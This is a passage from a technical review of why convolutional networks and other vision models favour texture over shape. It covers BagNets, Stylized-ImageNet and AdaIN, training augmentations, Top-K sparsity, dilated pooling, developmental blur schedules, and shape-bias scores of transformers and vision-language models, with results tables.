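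With 33-pixel patches, the BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, level with AlexNet, and 9-pixel patches still gave about 70%.

BagNets' most informative patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. For flamingos the patches showed beaks, and for book jackets they showed lettering. Much of the evidence lay along objects' contours, and for animals the eyes and legs mattered. The result therefore shows that local evidence, which includes local shape as well as texture, is nearly enough to classify ImageNet images.

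Small patches can be enough to classify a picture without being all that an ordinary network uses. People can read most printed words with the lower half of the letters covered, but they don't normally ignore the lower half. ResNet-50 makes top-5 errors on about 7% of pictures and the best BagNet on about 12%, so ResNet-50 presumably uses some information from larger areas.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks add up evidence from each image patch separately, as BagNets do. If hiding a wheel lowers a BagNet's score for "bicycle" by 2 and hiding part of the frame lowers it by 1, hiding both must lower it by 3. A network whose score depends on the wheel and frame appearing together might lose 3 points whether one or both are hidden. The researchers masked patches one at a time and all together, and checked how well the separate losses predicted the joint loss. In VGG-16, parts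 more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction.

VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on images scrambled by texture synthesis. This second test favours VGG-16, because the scrambling preserves the feature statistics of a very similar network. Together, the tests are decent evidence that VGG-16 works somewhat like a BagNet, and weaker evidence that ResNet-50 does. They don't explain why a network that could learn to use either shape or texture would end up relying on texture.

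### Training pictures and augmentation

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to name either the shape or the texture of images that had both. In one set, copies of a small letter (the texture) formed a large letter (the shape), so the two tasks were equally hard in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large ones.

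They conclude that the bias seems to come from training on ImageNet, not from CNNs' built-in tendencies. That goes a bit too far. When texture varies freely and only shape predicts the label, the network has to learn shape. In ImageNet photographs both cues predict the label, and a network that can easily learn either one might still favour texture.

Their better evidence comes from changing how ImageNet photographs are cropped during training. Standard training cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it. Nearly half of these crops contain less than half of the picture, so they often cut off an object's outline but keep much of its surface. When the researchers used a fixed central crop instead, the shape-bias scores of four CNNs rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. None exceeded 38%, so random cropping strengthens a preference for texture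 that exists without it.

They then altered the appearance of a random half of the training pictures. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with random crops. Cutout blanks out a square, and Sobel filtering keeps mainly edges. The changes in the last five rows are cumulative.

| Change to training | Shape-bias score | Change in points | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
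| None | 19.5% | – | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Quarter-turn rotations | 19.4% | −0.1 | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | +1.9 | 12.3% | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8% | +5.3 | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |
| Blur | 25.2% | +5.7 | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | +6.3 | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Noise | 30.7% | +11.2 | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion and blur | 30.7% | +11.2 | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
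| … and noise | 36.1% | +16.6 | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| … and crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | +29.2 | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| … on three quarters of pictures | 55.2% | +35.7 | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| … and training three times as long | 62.2% | +42.7 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The rows for noise alone and for colour distortion with blur have the same values for all three conflict-image figures but different ImageNet accuracies, so one of them may contain a copying error. The overall trend doesn't depend on either row.

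In the last row, shape answers replace texture answers almost one for one. The share of answers that match neither cue barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.4%, so the higher score isn't a side effect of failing to recognise textures. But the network lost 5.5 points of ImageNet accuracy, which suggests that texture is useful for classifying those photographs.

Blur and noise presumably make texture a less reliable guide during training because they damage fine surface detail more than outlines. But a change that weakens a preference doesn't necessarily reverse what caused it. The images also aren't the only influence. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 on just the 16 everyday categories, higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) also increased shape bias, even though the photographs were the same.

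ImageNet's labels are another suspect, because telling dog breeds apart often means looking at the coat. To test this, the researchers trained networks by methods that need no labels, froze the convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers on ImageNet's classes. An ordinary supervised ResNet-50 scored 21.9% in this comparison. The alternatives scored as follows:

- 14.4% for learning to respond alike to altered copies of one picture, with a method called Exemplar,
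- 31.9% for BigBiGAN, which learns to generate pictures and to encode them,
- 32.3% for predicting the angle of a rotated picture,
- 37.0% for SimCLR, which also matches altered copies but uses stronger alterations.

SimCLR's advantage seems to come from its alterations, because a supervised network trained with the same ones scored 40.4%. The rotation network's gain came mostly from a drop in texture answers, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while its shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. All of these networks still preferred texture, so fine-grained labels can't be the whole explanation. They could be part of it, because the retrained layers learned from those labels.

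### Predictive features and available features

A network may favour texture because texture is easier to learn, even where shape would predict the label just as well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

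In a set of 100 pictures from two classes, each picture might contain a coloured square and a coloured circle. If the square's colour indicates the right class in 90 pictures and the circle's colour does so in 85, the square is more predictive. But if the circle covers four times as many pixels, it is more available. When a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was trained on pictures of this kind, it relied on the larger circle more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

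They also removed the pictures and worked with bare numbers. Each feature *i* is a number $z_i$ whose sign indicates the class with probability $\rho_i$, its predictivity. The network receives

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where *s* is the more available "shortcut" feature, *c* is the more predictive "core" feature, each *w* is a fixed random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and each $\alpha$ is an amplification. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it any more informative. Linear models were relatively unaffected by this. One hidden layer that sets negative sums to zero, as CNNs do, was enough to produce a bias towards the amplified feature, and extra layers increased it.

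Hermann and colleagues showed that in a very wide network with one such layer, the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i \mu_i$ dominates, where $\mu_i$ is the distance of each class's average from zero. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the core feature dominates when both features are amplified equally. If the shortcut is amplified four times as much, its product rises to 4.15 and it dominates instead. The derivation uses several approximations, and the simulations often used much larger ratios, up to 64 in one experiment, so the exact tipping point shouldn't be taken literally.

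Texture plausibly has high availability because it is repeated across an object. Fur covers most of a cat, and almost any patch shows the texture, while the cat has only one outline. The tests with masked backgrounds also suggested that this coverage matters. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, masking the background raised a trained ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 21.4% to 66.3%, and shrinking the masked object to a quarter of its size raised the score further, to 89.1%.

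Masking was the more impressive step because it tripled the shape answers, from about 14% to 44% of all images. At a quarter of the size, shape answers fell back to 38%, and the score rose only because texture answers almost disappeared. These experiments changed the pictures after training, so they show how a network weighs the cues it has learned but don't explain why it learned them.

The main weakness of the availability account is that nobody has measured the availability of texture in ImageNet independently of the preference it is supposed to explain. In the artificial data, the researchers set availability by hand. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, they inferred it from the network's excessive use of the background, then supported the inference by showing that shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of the birds. Hermann and Lampinen's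 networks preferred shape to texture when both predicted the label, so texture isn't always the more available cue.

The two properties may also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation to the true label. If so, a texture could become more available to a network partly because it predicts ImageNet's labels well.

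### Blurred beginnings

Newborns see very little fine detail, while a CNN is trained on sharp photographs from the start. Children who have had cataracts removed start with sharper vision than a newborn, and some have lasting trouble with the arrangement of parts. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) describes a hypothesis that they have this trouble because they missed the blurry phase. Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a CNN for faces and reported that training on blurred pictures before sharp ones made it better at recognising faces over a range of blur. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that CNNs rely too much on fine detail because their training lacks blurry pictures.

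In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) tested whether training on blurred images affects shape bias. They trained AlexNet on 16 everyday categories in four ways: with only sharp pictures, with only blurred pictures, with half of the pictures blurred throughout training, and with blur that decreased in steps, leaving only sharp pictures for the last third of training. They repeated each version with eight sets of starting weights.

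Training with half the pictures blurred made the network about as tolerant of blur as people are, while the infant-like schedule hardly helped. Shape bias rose most in the network that saw only blurred pictures, less with the mixture and least with the infant-like schedule, but stayed far below the human level in all three. With 1,000 classes, blur had little effect on shape bias, though those networks could barely classify the hybrids by either shape or texture.

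The networks trained partly on blurred pictures also did no better than the one trained on sharp pictures when the researchers covered alternate tiles of a photograph in grey, which hides local detail but leaves the layout visible. These results are evidence against blur being the main thing missing from network training. They also suggest that whatever a network learns from early blur fades once the blur stops. Avberšek and colleagues found the same pattern in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, where the benefits lasted only if blurred pictures stayed in the training.

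Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a schedule that reduces blur and increases colour and contrast sensitivity. To simulate contrast sensitivity, a program splits each picture into wave patterns from coarse to fine and deletes those too weak to see at the simulated age. The cutoff falls as training proceeds.

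On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 90%, with lower accuracy. The researchers also trained networks with only some of the changes:

| Simulated development | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
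| Blur only | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The small effect of blur fits the earlier results. Contrast matters more, perhaps because weak wave patterns make up much of a picture's texture and strong ones make up its main structure. Contrast sensitivity also matures later than acuity, so the deletions continue for longer. Shuffling the simulated ages produced fewer shape answers than presenting them in chronological order.

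These results are good evidence that changing the training images can largely reverse the preference for texture, but weaker evidence about infants. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings and chose among them partly by shape bias, although the chosen settings then worked on two larger datasets without adjustment. Deleting weak patterns may also work simply because it removes texture, whether or not the result resembles what a baby sees. Each row of the table comes from a single trained network.

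### Is convolution to blame?

Kayyam attributes the preference for texture to convolution rather than to "data or optimization alone", because small filters mainly capture local statistics and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, changing the training images changes a network's predictions but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. Kayyam proposes architectures that represent how parts fit into wholes, or that have feedback connections.

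Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from about 22% to about 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet. The architecture stayed the same, so convolution and pooling can't by themselves determine whether a network relies more on texture or shape.

Kayyam can reply that a high score doesn't mean a network detects global shape, and the results of Wen and colleagues and of Doshi and colleagues support that reply for stylized training. But that claim is about sensitivity to arrangement, not preference for texture, and the training pictures affect sensitivity to arrangement too. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of them, one trained on stylized pictures in 14.3%, and one trained with the developmental schedule in 36.2%. Even the highest figure is low,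 so convolution may well impose a limit, but these networks had clearly not reached it with ordinary training.

Kayyam's own comparison further weakens the argument. Besides CNNs, it included a vision transformer and a plain network in which every unit receives every pixel. Like the CNNs, both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The plain network has no small filters or pooling, so its result suggests that something about the pictures or the learning process favoured texture.

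Architecture has some influence when the training is the same, as the gap between Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's AlexNet and VGG-16 showed. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher shape bias. But resemblance to the brain didn't reliably increase shape bias. Of three networks modelled on the primate visual system, one with feedback connections had a shape bias of 36.7%, while the one that best matched brain and behavioural data had 20.3%.

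They also replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention and trained the resulting network the same way. It scored 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary version. This is the closest thing to a direct test of convolution, and it provides no evidence that removing convolution helps. However, each position in that network could attend only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so attention across the whole picture might still make a difference.

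## Training methods that raise the shape-bias score

Changing the training images can nearly quadruple ResNet-50's shape-bias score, whereas replacing convolution with attention hardly changed it. Geirhos and colleagues showed this increase with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which they repainted each image in the style of an unrelated painting. Texture therefore no longer predicts the label, while the objects' larger contours mostly survive. Later methods change the labels, emphasise outlines or alter the network itself. Kim and colleagues warned that the score can also rise when a network just gets worse at using texture, so we need to measure shape and texture separately to know what a method has done.

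### Repainting ImageNet

The style-transfer method used to make the cue-conflict images adjusts a picture's pixels over hundreds of steps. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a small picture. At that rate, processing ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would take one graphics card about seven months. Their own method takes less than 0.03 seconds per picture, or about ten hours for all of ImageNet.

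The method is called AdaIN, short for adaptive instance normalisation. The first layers of a trained VGG-19 turn the photograph and the painting into feature maps. AdaIN then shifts and stretches each of the photograph's feature maps until its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting's map for the same filter. Finally, a decoder, a second network that Huang and Belongie trained to turn feature maps back into pictures, produces the repainted photograph. If *x* is one feature map of the photograph and *y* is the painting's map for the same filter, with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ* taken over all positions, the new map is

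$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Suppose a filter that detects brushstrokes responds with 1, 7, 9 and 15 at four positions of a photograph, so its mean is 8 and its standard deviation is 5. In the painting, the same filter has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. AdaIN changes the first value to 10 × (1 − 8)/5 + 20 = 6, and the four values become 6, 18, 22 and 34. The overall amount of brushstroke and how much it varies now match the painting, but the strongest response is still at the fourth position, as it was in the photograph, so the photograph's layout is preserved.

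Geirhos and colleagues took their styles from 79,434 paintings and applied them at full strength. They restyled each photograph only once, so a network is trained on the same version of it in every pass through the data. Each painting was used for about 16 photographs on average.

Speed was one reason for using AdaIN to make the training images. The other was that if the cue-conflict images had been made by the same method, a high score might only show that the network had got used to that method. The two methods are still closely related, because both change the statistics of VGG-19's features. AdaIN matches the mean and standard deviation of each feature map, and these determine the diagonal of the Gram matrix: for a map with *N* positions, $G_{ii} = N(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)$. AdaIN does not match the other entries, which record the features that occur together. The filled silhouettes are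 a more independent test because they involve no style transfer. On these, too, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave more shape answers than the ordinary one.

### What stylized training does

Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 22% to 81% and also moved AlexNet and VGG-16 towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which use only small image patches, on the stylized images to test whether a network could still classify them by texture. The table gives top-5 accuracies.

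| Network | ImageNet, tested on ImageNet | ImageNet, tested on Stylized | Stylized, tested on Stylized | Stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

BagNet-9's fall from 70.0% to 10.0% is good evidence that small patches of texture are no longer enough to classify the images. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that Stylized-ImageNet forces a network to combine information over long distances, but the table doesn't quite show that. BagNet-33 still classifies almost half of the stylized images correctly, and ResNet-50's remaining advantage could come from parts wider than 33 pixels but much smaller than the object, such as a dog's head. The odd-one-out test and the visual anagrams also gave no sign that stylized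 training makes CNNs more sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

ResNet-50 transferred much better from stylized pictures to photographs (82.6%) than in the other direction (16.4%). This gap is weaker evidence for learning from shape than it appears, because only one of the two networks had trained on both kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues started their stylized training from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so that network had already learned from ordinary photographs. The ImageNet network had never seen a stylized picture. Sixty passes through the stylized pictures may have erased much of the first network's advantage, but we can't tell how much.

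Stylized training alone also lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. Geirhos and colleagues recovered most of this loss by training on the stylized and original images together. They recovered the rest by training that network further on ImageNet alone. They also built each network into Faster R-CNN, a standard system for finding objects in a picture, and tested it on PASCAL VOC. The detection score (mean average precision, or mAP) is high if the system finds most objects of each class with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

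| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection score (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the better detection to shape, because the boxes follow the outer limits of objects and a network that relies on shape should place them better. But in their own table, the network trained only on stylized pictures detects objects no better than the ordinary one, despite a shape-bias score of 81%. The best detector finished training with 60 passes through ordinary photographs, and by Islam and colleagues' estimate it had only slightly more "shape" units than the ordinary network. More varied training pictures could explain the improvement without any strong preference for shape.

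Kim and colleagues' single-cue images measure the effect of joint training on shape and texture recognition separately. Most of the change in shape bias came from better recognition of contours, with a smaller loss in recognition of texture.

### Labels for both cues

A network that ignores texture loses useful evidence. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) show a fur coat that their shape-biased network classified as a poncho and their texture-biased network classified as an Egyptian cat. They wanted a network that would use both shape and texture.

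Their hybrids combine two ImageNet photographs instead of a photograph and a painting, so the texture also belongs to a class. A picture might have the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon. If $y_s$ is the label for the shape and $y_t$ the label for the texture, the hybrid's label is

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1 - \gamma)\, y_t$$

The shape label has weight γ, and the texture label has weight 1 − γ. The method uses γ = 0.8, so the network is trained to give a hybrid with a chimpanzee's shape and a lemon's texture 80% probability of being "chimpanzee" and 20% of being "lemon". The method makes new hybrids throughout training, using AdaIN at half strength, and trains the network on them alongside ordinary photographs. Because hybrids and photographs have different statistics, the network normalises its activations separately for each.

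This raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%, while labelling the same hybrids by shape alone gave 76.2%. ResNet-152 improved from 78.6% to 79.8%, but ordinary training for twice as long was enough to reach 79.1%. Doubling the training did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain ResNet-50's gain here, and it probably doesn't explain the similar gain of Geirhos and colleagues' best network either.

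Li and colleagues tested the network's use of shape and texture on separate datasets instead of calculating a shape-bias score. For shape, they used sketches and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes. For texture, they used two collections of surfaces and materials, and retrained the network's final layer on each before testing.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Hybrids labelled by shape | Hybrids labelled by texture | Hybrids labelled by both |
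|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 23.8% | 27.9% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| Kylberg textures | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Flickr materials | 74.6% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 75.8% |

When trained with both labels, the network got better at shape without getting worse at texture. The Kylberg results are weak evidence of this because every network scored above 99%, but on the material photographs, where a loss could have shown up, it improved slightly. The gains on sketches and artwork are unlikely to come just from a greater tolerance of pictures that don't look like photographs. The network in the third column trained on hybrids made in the same way, but with texture labels, and it hardly improved on sketches.

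Li and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the shape-labelled and texture-labelled networks, which gave 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Since neither network alone beat ordinary training, this supports their view that shape and texture carry different information. The single network with mixed labels does almost as well with half the computation.

These results don't measure which cue the debiased network follows when shape and texture conflict. Its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose from 7.4% to 17.4%, far below the 56.2% of a network trained on that dataset, so an unrelated texture still misleads it easily. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the method is meant to use both cues.

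### Edges and outlines

A more direct approach is to train the network on images that contain little except edges. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith did this with Sobel filtering. Their network's shape-bias score rose modestly, mostly because it gave fewer texture answers, and its ImageNet accuracy fell.

Lee and colleagues introduced shape-focused augmentation in 2022. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as giving an object and its background different styles. A cat might get one style and the sofa behind it another. The image still contains textures, but they are no longer reliable clues to what the object is. The boundary remains visible as a change of texture, whatever the two textures are. This should encourage a network to use outlines, but perhaps only parts of them, since the outline of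 the cat's ears may be enough to identify it.

### Keeping only the strongest responses

In the same paper, Li and colleagues propose changing the network instead of the pictures. They add a Top-K layer, which keeps the strongest responses in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. This imitates the primary visual cortex of macaques, where only about 4 to 6 of every 1,000 neurons respond strongly to any given photograph. If a map has 100 positions and K is 20%, the layer keeps the 20 responses with the largest absolute values.

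They hypothesised that strong responses carry an object's structure and weak ones its texture. To test this, they synthesised pictures from VGG-16's Gram matrices with and without the strongest responses. The pictures made without them lost much of their structure and looked more like plain textures. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the largest responses dominate a Gram matrix and deleting them would probably remove a lot of whatever the picture contained.

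Li and colleagues then added Top-K to already trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks. With K at 10% or 20%, the networks' shape-bias scores rose to match or exceed those of the best vision transformers in their comparison. The effect varied widely between categories, and their category-by-category comparison uses the best of the sparse versions, which makes the method look better than it is.

The weights stayed the same, so these networks can't have learned anything new about shape. Removing weak responses may have uncovered shape information that texture had outweighed, or it may only have eliminated texture answers. Comparing the number of shape answers before and after would distinguish these explanations, but the score alone doesn't.

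Training with a Top-K layer provides better evidence because the results are measured by accuracy rather than the shape-bias ratio. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet classes with distinctive shapes, then tested it on ordinary pictures and on copies restyled with AdaIN. In one variant, they replaced all the responses that the Top-K layer kept in a feature map with their average, so the next layer received the locations of the strong responses but not their differences in strength.

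| ResNet-18 | Set 1, ordinary | Set 1, repainted | Set 2, ordinary | Set 2, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| With Top-K | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| With Top-K, strengths averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Top-K helped the network recognise more repainted objects and slightly more ordinary ones, so the improvement didn't come only from losing texture information. Averaging the strengths of the strong responses made the network less accurate than the standard one on ordinary pictures, but not on repainted ones. Li and colleagues infer that much of the shape information lies in the positions of the strong responses.

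However, the ten classes have distinctive shapes, which makes the task easier, and it is unclear whether the gain would hold for all 1,000 classes, which include many similarly shaped dog breeds. A network can also recognise repainted objects without being sensitive to the whole object. When Doshi and colleagues tested CNNs on visual anagrams, top-k pruning had raised the networks' shape bias but not their use of the arrangement of parts.

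### Wider pooling

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) dilate the max-pooling windows of a trained network and leave its filters unchanged. A 3 × 3 max-pooling window normally takes the largest of nine adjacent responses. With a dilation of 2, it skips every other position, so its nine values come from a 5 × 5 area. This is meant to make later layers respond to larger structures. The method takes little compute because only the final layer needs retraining.

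Sawada and colleagues applied it to ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and measured the network's accuracy on six small datasets, not its shape-bias score. They also tested an older alternative, an ImageNet-trained network whose 3 × 3 filters have wide gaps.

| Dataset | Standard | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes (MPEG-7) | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
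| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Dilated pooling is described as a shift towards shape, but it slightly lowers average accuracy on the first four datasets. Its largest gain on those four, 1.7 points on traffic signs, is about 16 of 953 pictures. Accuracy on textures and dog breeds fell by much more, so the method seems mainly to have reduced the use of texture. Some of the loss may have nothing to do with texture, because the frozen filters now receive input unlike their training data. The dog pictures also come from ImageNet, on which the standard network had learned to tell such breeds apart, so any disturbance to the network is likely to lower its accuracy on them.

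Dilated filters seem more likely to have improved the network's use of shape, because they raised accuracy on all four of the first datasets and left it almost unchanged on textures. But the network with dilated filters lost 26.5 points on dog breeds.

### When a shape bias is unwanted

Many dog breeds have similar outlines but different coats, so a network that ignores fine detail will confuse them. Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training describes the same problem with lemons and oranges.

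Sawada and colleagues propose a way to predict whether a shape-biased network will help on a given dataset. They smooth each picture to remove fine detail but keep strong edges, then calculate how similar its brightness pattern is to the original's, with 1 meaning identical. Sketches average 0.999 and dog breeds 0.699. They recommend a shape-biased network when the score is above 0.8, a threshold they chose using these same six datasets. Dilated pooling didn't help with sketches or anime faces, although the rule predicted that it would.

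The index also measures how much fine detail the pictures contain, not whether that detail distinguishes the classes. Photographs of patterned cups and patterned plates would get a low value, even though shape distinguishes the cups from the plates.

Choosing the wrong cue can do more harm in medicine. Doctors who check a mole by the ABCD rule look at its asymmetry, the irregularity of its border, the variation in its colour and the structures that a dermatoscope reveals inside it. Only the first two concern shape. In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) question whether networks for this task should favour shape just because people are generally thought to. They found that different collections of skin-lesion images have different biases, so a method that suits one collection may not suit another.

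For skin images, colour may matter more than texture. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost little accuracy on these images when they smoothed away the texture. But stylized training also replaces a picture's colours, so a network trained that way would learn to disregard the colour variation that doctors look for in a suspicious mole.

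## Vision transformers, very large models and vision-language models

Since 2021, researchers have reported shape-bias scores far above the 22% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and in one case above the human average of 96%. The high-scoring models may differ from ResNet-50 in their architecture, their size, the amount of data they were trained on, and whether they learned to generate images or learned from language. Most differ in several of these ways, so we can't tell from a high score which difference produced it.

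The scores below are all for tests on the original cue-conflict images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured the first five in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, and Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) reported the other three in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*.

| Model | Main changes from ResNet-50 | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | 22% |
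| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, more labelled pictures | 45% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions instead of class labels, more pictures | 21% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer, larger model, captions, more pictures | 60% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | As for CLIP ViT-L/14, plus a language model that answers questions | 68% |
| ViT-22B | Transformer, very large model, 4 billion pictures | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generates pictures from captions, larger model, more pictures | 93% |
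| Imagen | As for Stable Diffusion | 99% |

### Does attention favour the whole object?

A ViT can combine distant patches in its first layer, while a CNN needs many layers to do so. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) adds that attention adapts to the picture's content, whereas each CNN unit receives input from a fixed area.

These are only weak reasons to expect transformers to use global shape more. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* that attention layers can also learn to behave like convolutions.

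Tuli and colleagues compared four ViTs with a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, from ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. The ViTs had higher shape-bias scores. The amount of data can't explain this difference, but the models also differed in size and training details.

They also tested whether the models made the same mistakes as people. The simplest measure is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong about the same picture. But two accurate observers will often agree by chance, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. If the two accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, and the observed rate of agreement is $c_{\text{obs}}$, then

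$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person gets 80% of the pictures right and a model gets 60%. They would agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is 0.22/0.44 = 0.5.

By this measure, the ViTs were closer to people than the ResNet was. But Tuli and colleagues also compared which wrong answers the models gave. Of the 240 possible confusions among the sixteen categories, such as calling a car a truck, the ResNet's were distributed more like people's. The shape-bias score doesn't measure this, because the only errors it counts are those that match the picture's texture.

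The researchers then trained the smallest ViT and the ResNet further on altered pictures, using much the same rotations, blur, noise and colour distortion as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith. Shape bias rose in both models, so transformers also respond to changes in the training pictures. However, the ResNet's errors became less like people's, while the ViT's similarity to people didn't change significantly. Evidently, increasing a model's shape bias doesn't necessarily make its errors more like people's.

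A transformer can also be designed to separate shape from texture. Gavrikov and colleagues cite work by Naseer and colleagues (2021) on ViTs that represent the two in separate tokens, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. This should make shape easier to read out, but whether the model classified images by shape or texture would still depend on how its final layers weighted the tokens.

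Shape bias may depend on how far information can travel within a layer, whether or not the layer uses attention. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) tests this idea with RepLKNet, a CNN that has filters up to 31 positions wide. RepLKNet had a much higher shape bias than CNNs with small filters, and a higher one than Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. A version of RepLKNet with ordinary 3 × 3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152. Limited range would also explain why Hermann, Chen and Kornblith saw no gain when they replaced ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, since each position could attend only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood.

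Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on their single-cue images. Across 14 CNNs, those with wider receptive fields tended to recognize contours better (rank correlation 0.94) and textures worse (−0.91). Three of the 14 are BagNets, which are designed to have tiny receptive fields and probably account for much of the correlation. The relationship is weaker among ordinary CNNs. VGG-19, for example, had a higher shape sensitivity than ResNet-50 (0.61 versus 0.56), although its receptive field is less than two thirds as wide.

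### Transformers and CNNs with similar training

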